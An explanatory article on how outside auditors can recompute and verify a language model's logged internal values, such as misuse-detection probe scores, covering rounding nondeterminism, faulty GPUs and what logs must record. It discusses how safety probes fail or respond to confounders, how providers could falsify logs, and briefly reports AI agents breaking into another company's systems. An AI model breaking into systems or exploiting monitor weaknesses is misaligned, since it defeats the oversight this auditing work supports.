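# Auditing the Internal Values of an AI System from Its Logs

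## What an internal value is and what auditing one requires

An internal value is a number that a learned system computes on the way to its output. A chatbot computes an enormous quantity of them for every word of a reply and discards nearly all of them, but a few are worth keeping. The provider, which is the company that runs the model and keeps the log, may use one to decide whether a request looks like an attempt at hacking. A regulator may use another to check that the model on sale today is still the one it assessed. Auditing an internal value means establishing, without taking the provider's word for it, that the system computed the number in the log. The independent party that checks the log is the auditor.

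### From a prompt to the next token

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, and the standard architecture for these is the transformer (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and its entries are called activations. The weights, which are the numbers set during training, do not change while the model processes text.

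From the last hidden state the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, the leading token's probability rises to 0.87. A sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities. The computation from tokens to logits is called a forward pass.

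Generating a reply takes many forward passes, in two phases. Prefill runs all the prompt's tokens through the layers together and produces the first new token. Decode then produces the rest one at a time, with each new token becoming the next input. Attention needs two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer, and the server stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. According to *Stream2LLM* (2026), the cache holds 2Ld·h_kv/h numbers per token, where L is the number of layers, d the length of a hidden state, and h_kv/h the ratio of key-value heads to attention heads. For a model with 32 layers, hidden states of length 4,096 and a ratio of one quarter, that is 65,536 numbers per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens at two bytes per number. *DUAL-BLADE* (2026), a paper on moving the cache to disk, notes that it can easily outgrow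 the memory of the graphics processor (GPU).

Servers therefore vary how they process a request. They may batch it with different requests each time, split its prompt into pieces, or discard part of the cache and recompute it. This list comes from *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making inference repeatable. An auditor who runs a finished conversation through the model computes all its hidden states in one long prefill, whereas the server computed those for the reply during decode. The two methods would give the same hidden states in exact arithmetic, but rounding on real machines can make them differ.

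### Who wants which value

Outside auditors want access to a model's hidden states because its answers may not reveal what they are looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them increasing access: outputs, then logits, then hidden layers from the output inward. For estimating a fairness gap (the difference in a classifier's average predictions for two groups), extra queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than hidden layers did. Access was decisive for catching a developer who answers an auditor's query by substituting the model's response to a different input. Access to one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, but access to additional layers was not. The fairness and substitution tests used small classifiers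 that the researchers trained themselves, so they are indirect evidence about large models.

**Token log-probabilities**, the logarithms of the probabilities at T = 1, matter to anyone who depends on a model staying the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists developers who fear regressions, researchers who want to repeat an experiment, and regulators who assessed a model once and assume that the provider still serves it. The paper's check sends the letter "x" and looks at the log-probabilities for a one-token reply. These vary even between identical requests, so the check compares averages.

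**Router choices** exist only in a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Engineers who train such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, have a practical reason to record these choices, because they generate text with one piece of software and train with another. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) notes that the two can pick different experts for the same input and weights, which widens the gap between their outputs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) addresses this by logging which experts the router chose during generation and using the same ones in training. *T1* (2026), on training agents to work at a computer terminal, adopts this method but cautions that the quality of the record limits how well it works.

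An auditor may also want to know why a router chose particular experts. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, gave their routers a small extra memory. Its contribution to each choice can be split exactly into the contributions of earlier updates. Removing the memory's contribution changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in one model family and 69.9% in another. The split does not cover information that reaches the router through the ordinary hidden states.

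A **value estimate** predicts the reward a system will eventually collect from its current state. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains one by training a small model to predict the final reward from a hidden state. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses such predictions as the baseline in reinforcement learning, so that training reinforces behavior that earns more reward than predicted. An auditor therefore needs both the reward and the baseline to explain why training pushed a model in a particular direction.

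**Probe scores** have the most immediate consequences. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes a hidden state and returns a score for some property, such as an intention to attack a computer system. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now used to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. It also reports that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones.

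### Reproducing, recomputing, comparing

Somebody who asks for an auditable value may be asking for any of three things.

1. The provider can reproduce the value: the same request, run again, gives the same number.
2. An outsider can recompute it from the log. The auditor starts from the logged inputs and the weights, makes no use of the logged value, and arrives at the same number or one close enough to count.
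3. The value means the same in different instances. An instance is one running deployment of a model, with its own hardware, software, settings and stored state.

Having one of these does not guarantee the next. Suppose a provider's server returns identical bits every time a request is repeated, but its log omits the standing instructions that the provider places before every user's message. The provider can reproduce any score, but an auditor working from the log feeds in a different sequence of tokens and gets different hidden states. Lack of access to the model also prevents an auditor from reproducing a score. Goyal and colleagues note that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not recompute its internal values, even if OpenAI could repeat a run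 exactly.

Even with a complete log and full access, an auditor may be unable to reproduce a computation exactly on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model whose training steps outsiders can replay, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Determinism means that a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment. Reproducibility, as the report uses the term, means that the result is identical bit for bit on different kinds of machine, so "cross-hardware reproducibility" is a clearer name. The "deterministic mode" of the usual machine-learning software provides only determinism. A provider can therefore truthfully report that a run repeats perfectly on its own GPU even if an auditor with another model of GPU never gets the same bits.

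Determinism needs a careful definition when the machine is a busy server. Chauvin and colleagues observe that most GPU routines repeat exactly if the whole batch of requests is the same, but a user's request is rarely processed in the same batch twice. Qin and colleagues therefore define determinism for the whole system. They fix the configuration, which covers the weights, the number formats and everything about the platform and software that can change the numbers. The same prompt and starting sampler state must then produce bit-for-bit identical logits, whatever else the server is doing. They add that a system could meet this definition and still compute the wrong logits every time.

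A recomputed value can match the logged one and still be useless for comparison. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight small networks from different random starts on each of two simple control tasks and kept a tamper-evident log of what they did. Replaying the recorded actions confirmed the log. But in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance, even though the behavioural rules Liu extracted from them overlapped substantially.

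Probes run into the problem whenever a provider updates a model and keeps the old probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this situation, in which the probe's weights, layer and alarm threshold stay fixed and only the underlying model changes. An auditor with both models could recompute every score from before and after the update without error, but that would not show whether a threshold chosen on the old model marks the same degree of danger on the new one.

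### A score of 0.902 and a score of 0.898

Suppose, to have a case to work with, that a provider watches for cyberattacks with a linear probe. The probe takes the hidden state h of the prompt's last token at one layer and computes

s = w·h + b

That is, it multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of a fixed list w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b to get the score s. If s exceeds 0.900, the system raises an alarm and suspends the account. One suspended user complains, and the logged score for that user is 0.902. The auditor runs the weights on the logged tokens on another machine and gets 0.898, which would not have raised an alarm. What can the auditor conclude from this difference?

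If the provider and the auditor used the same w and b, the constant b cancels, and the gap of 0.004 between their scores equals w·(h_provider − h_auditor). The gap therefore reflects only the difference between the hidden states along w. A large difference perpendicular to w would not change the score, so even identical values of s would not show that the hidden states matched. The gap also doesn't identify its own cause. It could come from ordinary rounding, a missing token, weights that the provider stored at lower precision without disclosing it, a newer version of w, or an edited log.

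Some evidence suggests that innocent differences rarely change a verdict. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained probes under one serving configuration and used them under others with different batch sizes and numerical precision. Accuracy on the prompt never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed, all of them within rounding distance of the boundary. If an alarm does flip, its score was probably just above the threshold. But whether 0.004 counts as rounding distance depends on the scale of this probe's scores and on the two configurations, which is why Khatri advises stating the serving configuration alongside the result. The auditor has to find out how much honest recomputations of this score vary. Without that figure, the mismatch can't support a conclusion that the log is false or that the alarm was sound.

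### The right number under the wrong name

Even if the auditor had reproduced 0.902 to the last bit, the user could still object that the probe does not detect cyberattacks at all, and the recomputation would not refute that.

Klein (2026) shows algebraically in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that high accuracy does not make a score valid either. Let T be 1 when the property is present and 0 otherwise, and let N be some other attribute, also 0 or 1. Compare two scores, s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. Under s₂, every case with the property scores at least 1 and every case without it scores at most α, so s₂ separates the two groups as perfectly as s₁ does, and an accuracy test would rate both as perfect. But s₂ also changes when N changes and T does not. If N is "contains a lot of security jargon", a defender's question that has the jargon but not the property scores α instead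 of 0, and a threshold below α would flag it.

Trained probes behave this way too. In one of Klein's experiments, probes rated the service in restaurant reviews after training on data resampled so that opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested them on pairs of reviews that differed in the opinion of the food but not of the service. For probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically equivalent to the best in accuracy, changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad and good service. Among probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses almost perfectly, swapping the gender in a biography moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the professions. Accuracy did not predict which probes' scores moved more.

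The fault lay mostly in the training data. When Klein trained on data in which the two attributes were uncorrelated, the systematic effect largely went away, and it was weak to begin with on product reviews with or without negations. The study covers linear probes on two mid-sized models, and the language models that screened the edited texts agreed with each other only poorly to moderately. Klein claims only that accuracy does not reliably show that a score ignores a particular other attribute. This matters for an audit because people who name a probe after its target tend to assume that it measures that target. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns of this confirmation bias.

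To check an internal value's name, as opposed to its number, the auditor needs a list of plausible confounders and pairs of inputs that differ in only one of them, and has to run the model on texts that no user sent.

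## Why the same model and input give different internal values

Computers store most of a language model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. When a result needs more digits than the format has, the machine rounds it. FP16, a common 16-bit format, keeps ten binary digits after the first. Neighboring values are 32 apart near 65,504, the largest number it can hold.

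Because of this rounding, the grouping of a sum can change the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding them from left to right gives 1, because the first two cancel exactly. Adding the last two first should give −65503, but FP16 cannot represent that number, so the machine rounds it to −65504, and adding 65504 then gives 0. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative. Every entry of a hidden state is computed through long sums like this. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, a matrix multiplication adds up 4,096 products for each number it produces.

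Two graphics cards can also give different results for the same short calculation. Badash and colleagues multiply the entries of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by those of (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) and add the products. The exact answer is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0. Badash and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they later report that the L40S's generation of chips follows the same structure as the A100's, so the example does not identify the cause.

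Their tests show that tensor cores, the units of a GPU that multiply matrices, add numbers differently from one generation to the next. These units work on 16 products at a time. The A100's generation adds the first eight to the running total and then the other eight. Hopper, the next data-center generation, adds all 16 in one step and keeps 25 binary digits where the older chips keep 24. An auditor who uses a Hopper card to check values from an A100 may therefore get different last digits, even with the provider's exact software.

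### What changes the order or the rounding

On a single GPU, batch size matters most. A kernel, the routine that carries out one operation on the GPU, divides its work among many cores. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. If the batch is small, there are too few sums to keep the cores busy, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts afterwards. It may also switch to a different tensor-core instruction, which adds numbers in its own order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrates the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669. The products in this test run to about a million and largely cancel, which magnifies the error.

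Attention sums over all the earlier tokens, so its result also depends on how the server has split up the conversation. Suppose a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens already in the KV cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. With nothing in the cache, the same 128 tokens fill four blocks. The keys and values are the same in both cases, but the kernel groups them differently. Splitting a long prompt into chunks has the same effect, since the earlier chunks are already in the cache when the kernel processes the next one.

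During decode, a single new token gives the GPU little work, so kernels usually divide the earlier tokens among the cores, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The number of pieces depends on how much other work the GPU has. Prefill rarely needs this division because it processes many tokens at once. An auditor's single long prefill can therefore give different hidden states from those the server computed during decode, even on the same GPU.

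In exact arithmetic, reusing a stored KV cache gives the same results as recomputing it, provided the cached text is the beginning of the new text. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text doesn't change them. On real machines the logits still differ slightly, so the paper's correctness test compares the chosen tokens and reports the largest logit difference separately.

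Providers split a model across several GPUs when it is too large for one. Each GPU computes part of a sum and the network combines the parts, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the sum is grouped. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of training at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, that a failed network card can also lead the communication software to combine the parts in a new pattern. When they ran one training configuration on five network layouts, each layout produced a different loss (the prediction error that training reduces).

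Two machines can produce different values even when they add in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues had to remove several such differences before outsiders could replay their training run. One came from the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end. Without it, the machine rounds the product and then rounds again after the addition. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, computing 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the product, 1.0201, is first rounded to 1.02, but 0.0001 if the machine rounds only at the end. The compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, determines which method is used, and this varies between compilers for different hardware.

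Platforms also handle subnormal numbers differently. These numbers are closer to zero than the format's smallest normal number, and calculating with them is slow. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default.

Random numbers differ much more between devices. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed, and on an NVIDIA GPU the sequence also depends on how the software divided the work. A forward pass on fixed text normally draws no random numbers, so these differences affect training and the choice of tokens, but not the hidden states of tokens already in a log.

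### Server load or thread timing

Thinking Machines attributes the variation in deployed language models mainly to changes in the number of other requests on the server. That number sets the batch size, which sets the order of the sums. A user who sends the same prompt twice can neither control nor see it. Engineers often blame thread timing instead. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the sum depends on which thread finishes first. Thinking Machines argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models in use. Kernels that add in order of arrival exist, but a typical forward pass contains none, and multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same bits every time.

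The company tested this on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 235 billion parameters. It requested 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, at temperature 0. The sampler always takes the most probable token at that setting (greedy decoding), so the completions should have been identical. Instead, the model produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

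The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. This is good evidence that batch size caused the differences, because the change left the GPU as parallel as before. But the test covers only one prompt, one model and one set of serving software. The post's wider claim, that varying load is the main reason nearly all commercial services give varying answers, is an inference from how such servers work. Timing matters more in training, because the standard backward pass for attention, which works out how to adjust the weights, can add numbers in the order they arrive. Zheng and colleagues got different values when they repeated one such operation on the same inputs.

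### How much the number format matters

Three months before that post, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how these differences affect benchmark scores. The paper attributes the changing order of sums to thread scheduling. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation and quotes a passage that appears in the paper as an example of it. The measurements don't depend on which explanation is right, because the experiments vary the configuration and not the timing.

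The team ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five tests of mathematics and programming. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Each model ran with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, using two or four L40S or A100 GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The team tested every configuration in three number formats. BF16, the usual choice for language models, keeps 7 binary digits after the first, FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points, on two of the mathematics tests.

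| Model | BF16: AIME'24 | BF16: MATH500 | FP16: AIME'24 | FP16: MATH500 | FP32: AIME'24 | FP32: MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

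The 9-point figure is less alarming than it looks because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Scores on the larger MATH500 hardly changed, but the text of the answers often did. For the first model in the table, more than 90% of the MATH500 answers in BF16 diverged at some point when the configuration changed, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24 in BF16, the length of that model's answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the internal values were stable.

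Replacing greedy decoding with random sampling and averaging over several runs reduced the spread in accuracy but did not eliminate it. On MATH500, with four runs per configuration, the first model's average still had a standard deviation of 0.32 points in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32. On AIME'24, with 64 runs, the standard deviation was smaller in BF16 (0.37) than in FP32 (0.74). Yuan and colleagues attribute this reversal to the small number of problems.

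Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the multiplication that needs it. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. The extra digits make the differences smaller, but the order of the additions can still vary, so neither method guarantees identical bits. An auditor also can't use FP32 to reproduce a score that the provider computed in BF16, because the recomputed score will be more accurate than the one in the log and so won't match it.

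### How a last-digit difference grows

In one of the paper's examples, two configurations gave the same answer up to a certain word, then diverged. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Under softmax at temperature 1, the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The logits for the two words therefore differed by about 0.125 in the first configuration and practically zero in the second. In BF16, neighboring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, which is an assumption, changing one of them by a single step was enough to change the word.

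Once the two runs choose different tokens, they are no longer doing the same computation. The chosen token becomes the next input, so every later hidden state belongs to a different text, and nothing forces the two texts to converge again. A rounding error that would otherwise have affected only the last digits has now changed the answer. Longer replies have more chances to diverge. If each token had an independent 0.03% chance of flipping (a made-up figure), a reply of 300 tokens would diverge about 9% of the time and a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens about 95% of the time. This fits the larger variation that Yuan and colleagues found in reasoning models, although they also found that the top two candidates are often nearly tied in those models.

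Random sampling can also turn a tiny difference in probability into a different token. A common method is to lay the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and pick the token whose interval contains a random number. If the first token has a probability of 0.6652 and the random number is 0.6651, the sampler picks that token. If the probability were 0.6650, the sampler would pick the next token with the same random number.

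Any step that turns a continuous value into a choice can amplify a difference in this way. Examples are the cyberattack probe's alarm threshold and, inside the forward pass, the router in a mixture of experts. A rounding difference causes a large change only when the options are nearly tied, so most tokens and verdicts stay the same. An auditor can avoid the largest differences by feeding in the tokens from the log instead of generating the reply again. A flipped word then cannot change the rest of the text, and the remaining differences come only from rounding and any choices made inside the model.

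### Rounding and broken chips

The differences so far arise on machines that work as designed, because the exact answer does not fit the format. A defective chip can also return a plainly wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the best measured rate in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, based on monitoring ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. Part of their system checks a matrix multiplication C = AB by comparing the row sums of C with A times the row sums of B, which should be equal. Rounding makes them differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so when the gap is suspicious, the system checks for an error by saving the inputs, repeating the calculation during idle time and comparing the bits. Another part compares results that training already computes twice.

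They confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the system checks only a sample of some operations and does not cover others, and the team found one more faulty GPU by other means. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second as the team removed bad chips.

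Other companies' figures are similar. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) attributed 37 interruptions of a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs to silent corruption or other numerical problems, and traced all 37 to seven servers. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. All these rates come from training, where chips run at full load for months, and they may be higher or lower in a fleet that serves users.

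Faults are hard to identify because they can be intermittent. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times under identical settings on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that some gave a wrong result on every replay of the triggering workload, while others did so in only a tiny fraction of replays. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, and the usual hardware warning signs, such as memory-error counts and temperature, were normal.

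The size of a discrepancy is not enough to tell whether a fault caused it. One of the defective GPUs was typically off by less than 0.001, which could be mistaken for rounding error. Conversely, when Zheng and colleagues changed the number of GPUs in a training job, the loss shifted more than it had with a faulty GPU.

A better test is to repeat the computation under fixed conditions. If the software adds in a fixed order, working GPUs of the same model must produce identical results to the last bit, so a machine that produces a different result has a fault. Salpekar and colleagues look for faulty servers by running the same short, deterministic training job on many of them and comparing the saved weights. An auditor could recompute the disputed score of 0.902 in the same way, but would need the provider's model of GPU, its software, and the size and layout of the original batch. A result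 of 0.898 from a different model of GPU would not show whether the provider's chip was faulty.

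## What a log must contain for the values to be recomputed

To recompute the disputed score of 0.902, an auditor needs the provider's exact weights and everything that entered the model before the score was produced. An ordinary chat log contains only the user's messages and the model's replies, which is much less than the auditor needs.

### Weights and tokens

The log should start with a hash of the weights. This is a short string calculated from the weight files, and it changes if any bit in them changes. Without it, the auditor might load a newer version with the same product name, and every hidden state would differ. Servers often run a lower-precision copy of the weights, so the provider should hash the copy that the server uses. The probe's numbers (w, b and the alarm threshold) need a hash too. A hash only identifies files, so somebody also has to keep the files for as long as an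 audit remains possible.

One hash of the weights per conversation may not be enough, because the weights can change partway through. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report by the developer RadixArk on its reinforcement learning software, describes a system that installs new weights while agents (models that use tools to work through a task over many turns) are still running. Turns of the same task can then come from different versions. A company that updates its chatbot one server at a time has a similar problem, because a request may reach a server that still has the old weights. RadixArk's software can confirm before an evaluation that every server has the expected version, and it checks afterwards that no request ran on a mixture of versions. An audit log needs to record the version for each turn, or for each token if the weights can change during a reply.

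The log must also contain the token IDs, the whole numbers that identify tokens in the model's vocabulary. Text can't replace them, because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A model might generate "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer might encode the finished word as one. An auditor who starts from the text would then have one token fewer than the server had, and the recomputed hidden states would differ from the server's from that point on.

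Agents add more ways to lose the original tokens. Between turns, software extracts tool calls from the model's output, runs the tools and rewrites the whole history for the next turn. According to *Miles v0.1*, this software may reformat a tool call's arguments, insert an empty object where there were no arguments, or drop the model's earlier reasoning. None of these changes raises an error, so an auditor who recomputes probabilities from the rewritten text may not realize that its token sequence differs from the original.

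RadixArk's solution is to save the exact token IDs after every turn and tokenize only the new text. The server must then check whether the history the agent sends back matches the saved one. The loosest built-in setting compares only the speaker and the visible text of each message. A message that calls a tool often has no visible text, so two messages with different tool calls can count as identical, and the record then keeps a call the agent never made. An auditor should therefore ask how the provider assembled the token record. Some agents also fork or condense their history during a task, so their logs must be trees with a branch for each version.

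Token IDs don't describe images or sound. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for text, images, audio and video in which placeholders stand for the media in the token sequence. Two requests with different photographs could therefore have identical token IDs. The log also needs the media files and the settings used to convert them into numbers, such as the resolution of an image or the choice of video frames.

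### Sampler settings and configuration

Once the reply's tokens are in the log, the auditor can recompute hidden states and probe scores without knowing how the sampler works. The auditor does need the sampler settings to check whether the model really chose those tokens. In the earlier three-token example, if the log gave the leading token's probability as 0.87 but omitted the temperature of 0.5, an auditor who assumed a temperature of 1 would get 0.67, a large discrepancy caused only by the wrong temperature.

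To reproduce the choice of each token, the auditor also needs the random number used to make it. A seed alone won't supply that number if the auditor uses a different type of processor. The provider can record the type of random number generator and the position in its sequence, or log the number drawn at each step, which takes about four bytes per token.

The log must also record the configuration, because without it the auditor can't tell whether rounding on the two setups could explain a gap of 0.004. The entry must be detailed, since one model can mix several number formats. *Miles v0.1* describes recipes in which most of a model runs in an 8-bit or 4-bit format while some parts stay in BF16, and an operator can change the format for particular layers. Even a format's name can be ambiguous. In the 4-bit format NVFP4, the software scales each block of 16 numbers so that the largest lands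 on a value the format can represent. An optional setting tries both 4 and 6 as that value and keeps whichever gives the smaller error, so two servers can run different numbers under the same format name even if they started from the same weights.

### State that outlasts a request

A reply can depend on data that was on the server before the request arrived, such as a KV cache reused for instructions that many conversations share. If the same weights produced the cached part, reusing it changes the results only by rounding. But if a provider updates the model without clearing the cache, the new model attends to keys and values from the old one, and neither set of weights alone will reproduce the result. The log should show which tokens had their keys and values read from a cache, and which model version and configuration computed them.

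The log must also contain the text of any retrieved documents. An assistant may search the web or a company's files before it answers, and the software inserts what it finds into the prompt. Logging the search query or the address of a page is not enough, because the page may have changed by the time of the audit. A complete token sequence already includes the retrieved text, but a log of only the visible conversation leaves it out.

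Many assistants also keep notes about a user between conversations. In *Transfiver*, Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) show that a log containing only prompts can miss the effects of this memory. They took 44 records of conversations in which a user had stated a fact and later changed it. In one condition, they left the outdated fact out of the prompt for a single turn. In the other, they marked it as retracted in the memory. The prompts for that turn were identical, so an auditor would compute the same hidden states for both. On the next turn, the outdated fact returned in 31 of the 44 cases in the first condition and in none in the second. A log of one turn's tokens is enough to recompute that turn, but replaying later turns also requires the contents of the memory.

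A few experimental designs store what they learn in weights that change during use. For these, the hash of the released weights identifies only the starting weights, so the log must contain either the changed weights or every update needed to rebuild them.

### How to test whether the log is complete

A provider can't be sure such a list is complete, so Park and colleagues propose a test. The provider saves the weights and the stored state, restores them in a fresh process, and supplies the same next input with the same random numbers. The restored system should arrive at the same next state as the original and the same output before decoding, which for a language model means the same logits. If it doesn't, something outside the saved state affects the result. The process has to be fresh because a restart clears any cache or variable that existed only in the old one.

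The underlying requirement is stricter than a single successful restart. Let S(H) be the state the system has saved after a history H. If S(H) = S(H′) for two different histories, then every possible continuation must lead to the same distribution of behavior after both. If the system failed to save a note about a user's allergy, for instance, the omission would make no difference until someone asked about food. The provider should therefore try many continuations and run each for several steps.

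Park and colleagues' own result shows that a test can easily miss gaps in a log. All 44 records looked the same after saving and reloading, even though the saved file left out where each fact came from, how important it was and how often the system had used it, and kept only the order of events, not their times. The test passed because the part of the system that reads the memory didn't use the missing information. A later version that used it would need a log that included it.

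On real servers, the provider also has to account for rounding. It should run the restored copy on the same type of machine with the same batch, or first measure how much the logits vary between identical runs. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a failure was caused by a missing log entry or by adding numbers in a different order.

### Logged values as comparison targets

Suppose the provider logs both the score of 0.902 and the hidden state that the probe read. The auditor multiplies the logged hidden state by w, adds b, and gets exactly 0.902. This proves only that the provider computed the score correctly from that hidden state. The hidden state could have come from another prompt or another model, and the result would be the same. To check the hidden state, the auditor has to recompute it from the tokens and the model's weights and compare the result with the logged one.

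*Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) followed this rule in a simulation of a robot that injects a drug under the retina. A small neural network proposes a needle movement, and fixed rules then limit it according to the stage of the operation. For example, once the needle's line is fixed, the rules remove any sideways motion. The log holds the observation, the stage, the network's proposal, each adjusted version of it and the final command. The audit recomputed the proposal, the adjustments and the final command from the observation, the stage, the saved network and the settings. It used the logged proposals and adjustments only for comparison, and all 96,350 commands matched exactly.

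The intermediate values were still worth logging, because they show where a fault occurred. You et al. inserted 2,496 artificial rule violations into the records. The operation's outcome alone never showed which rule had failed, the final command showed it in 44.2% of cases, and the full record showed it every time. The researchers designed these violations themselves, and the network was tiny compared with a language model. The result supports logging some intermediate values, but it can't show how many a language model would need.

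An auditor could also check one layer at a time, running each layer on its logged input and comparing the output with the next logged hidden state. In exact arithmetic, checking every layer this way would be valid. But with rounding, each comparison has to allow a small error, and a dishonest provider could use that allowance at all 32 layers to change the final score.

The reply's tokens are an exception because the auditor has to feed these outputs back into the model. The auditor can first check each token against the recomputed logits at that position. A token with almost no probability under those logits deserves an explanation.

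### What reinforcement learning shows about recomputation

Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning already recompute logged values on a very large scale. An inference engine, which is software built for fast generation, generates the replies. A separate training engine then runs the same tokens through the same weights to calculate how to update those weights. Much like an auditor, the training engine has the weights and the token IDs, and it recomputes the probability of every token the inference engine generated.

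Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the disagreement with a mismatch ratio:

k = p / q

The training engine gives the sampled token a probability of p, and the inference engine gave it q. If the two agree perfectly, k is 1. They then show that

k = p + (1 − p)·e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token, ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)). The same ε has very different effects on k depending on how confident the model is. If ε is 0.5, k is 1.58 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.006 for a token with p = 0.99.

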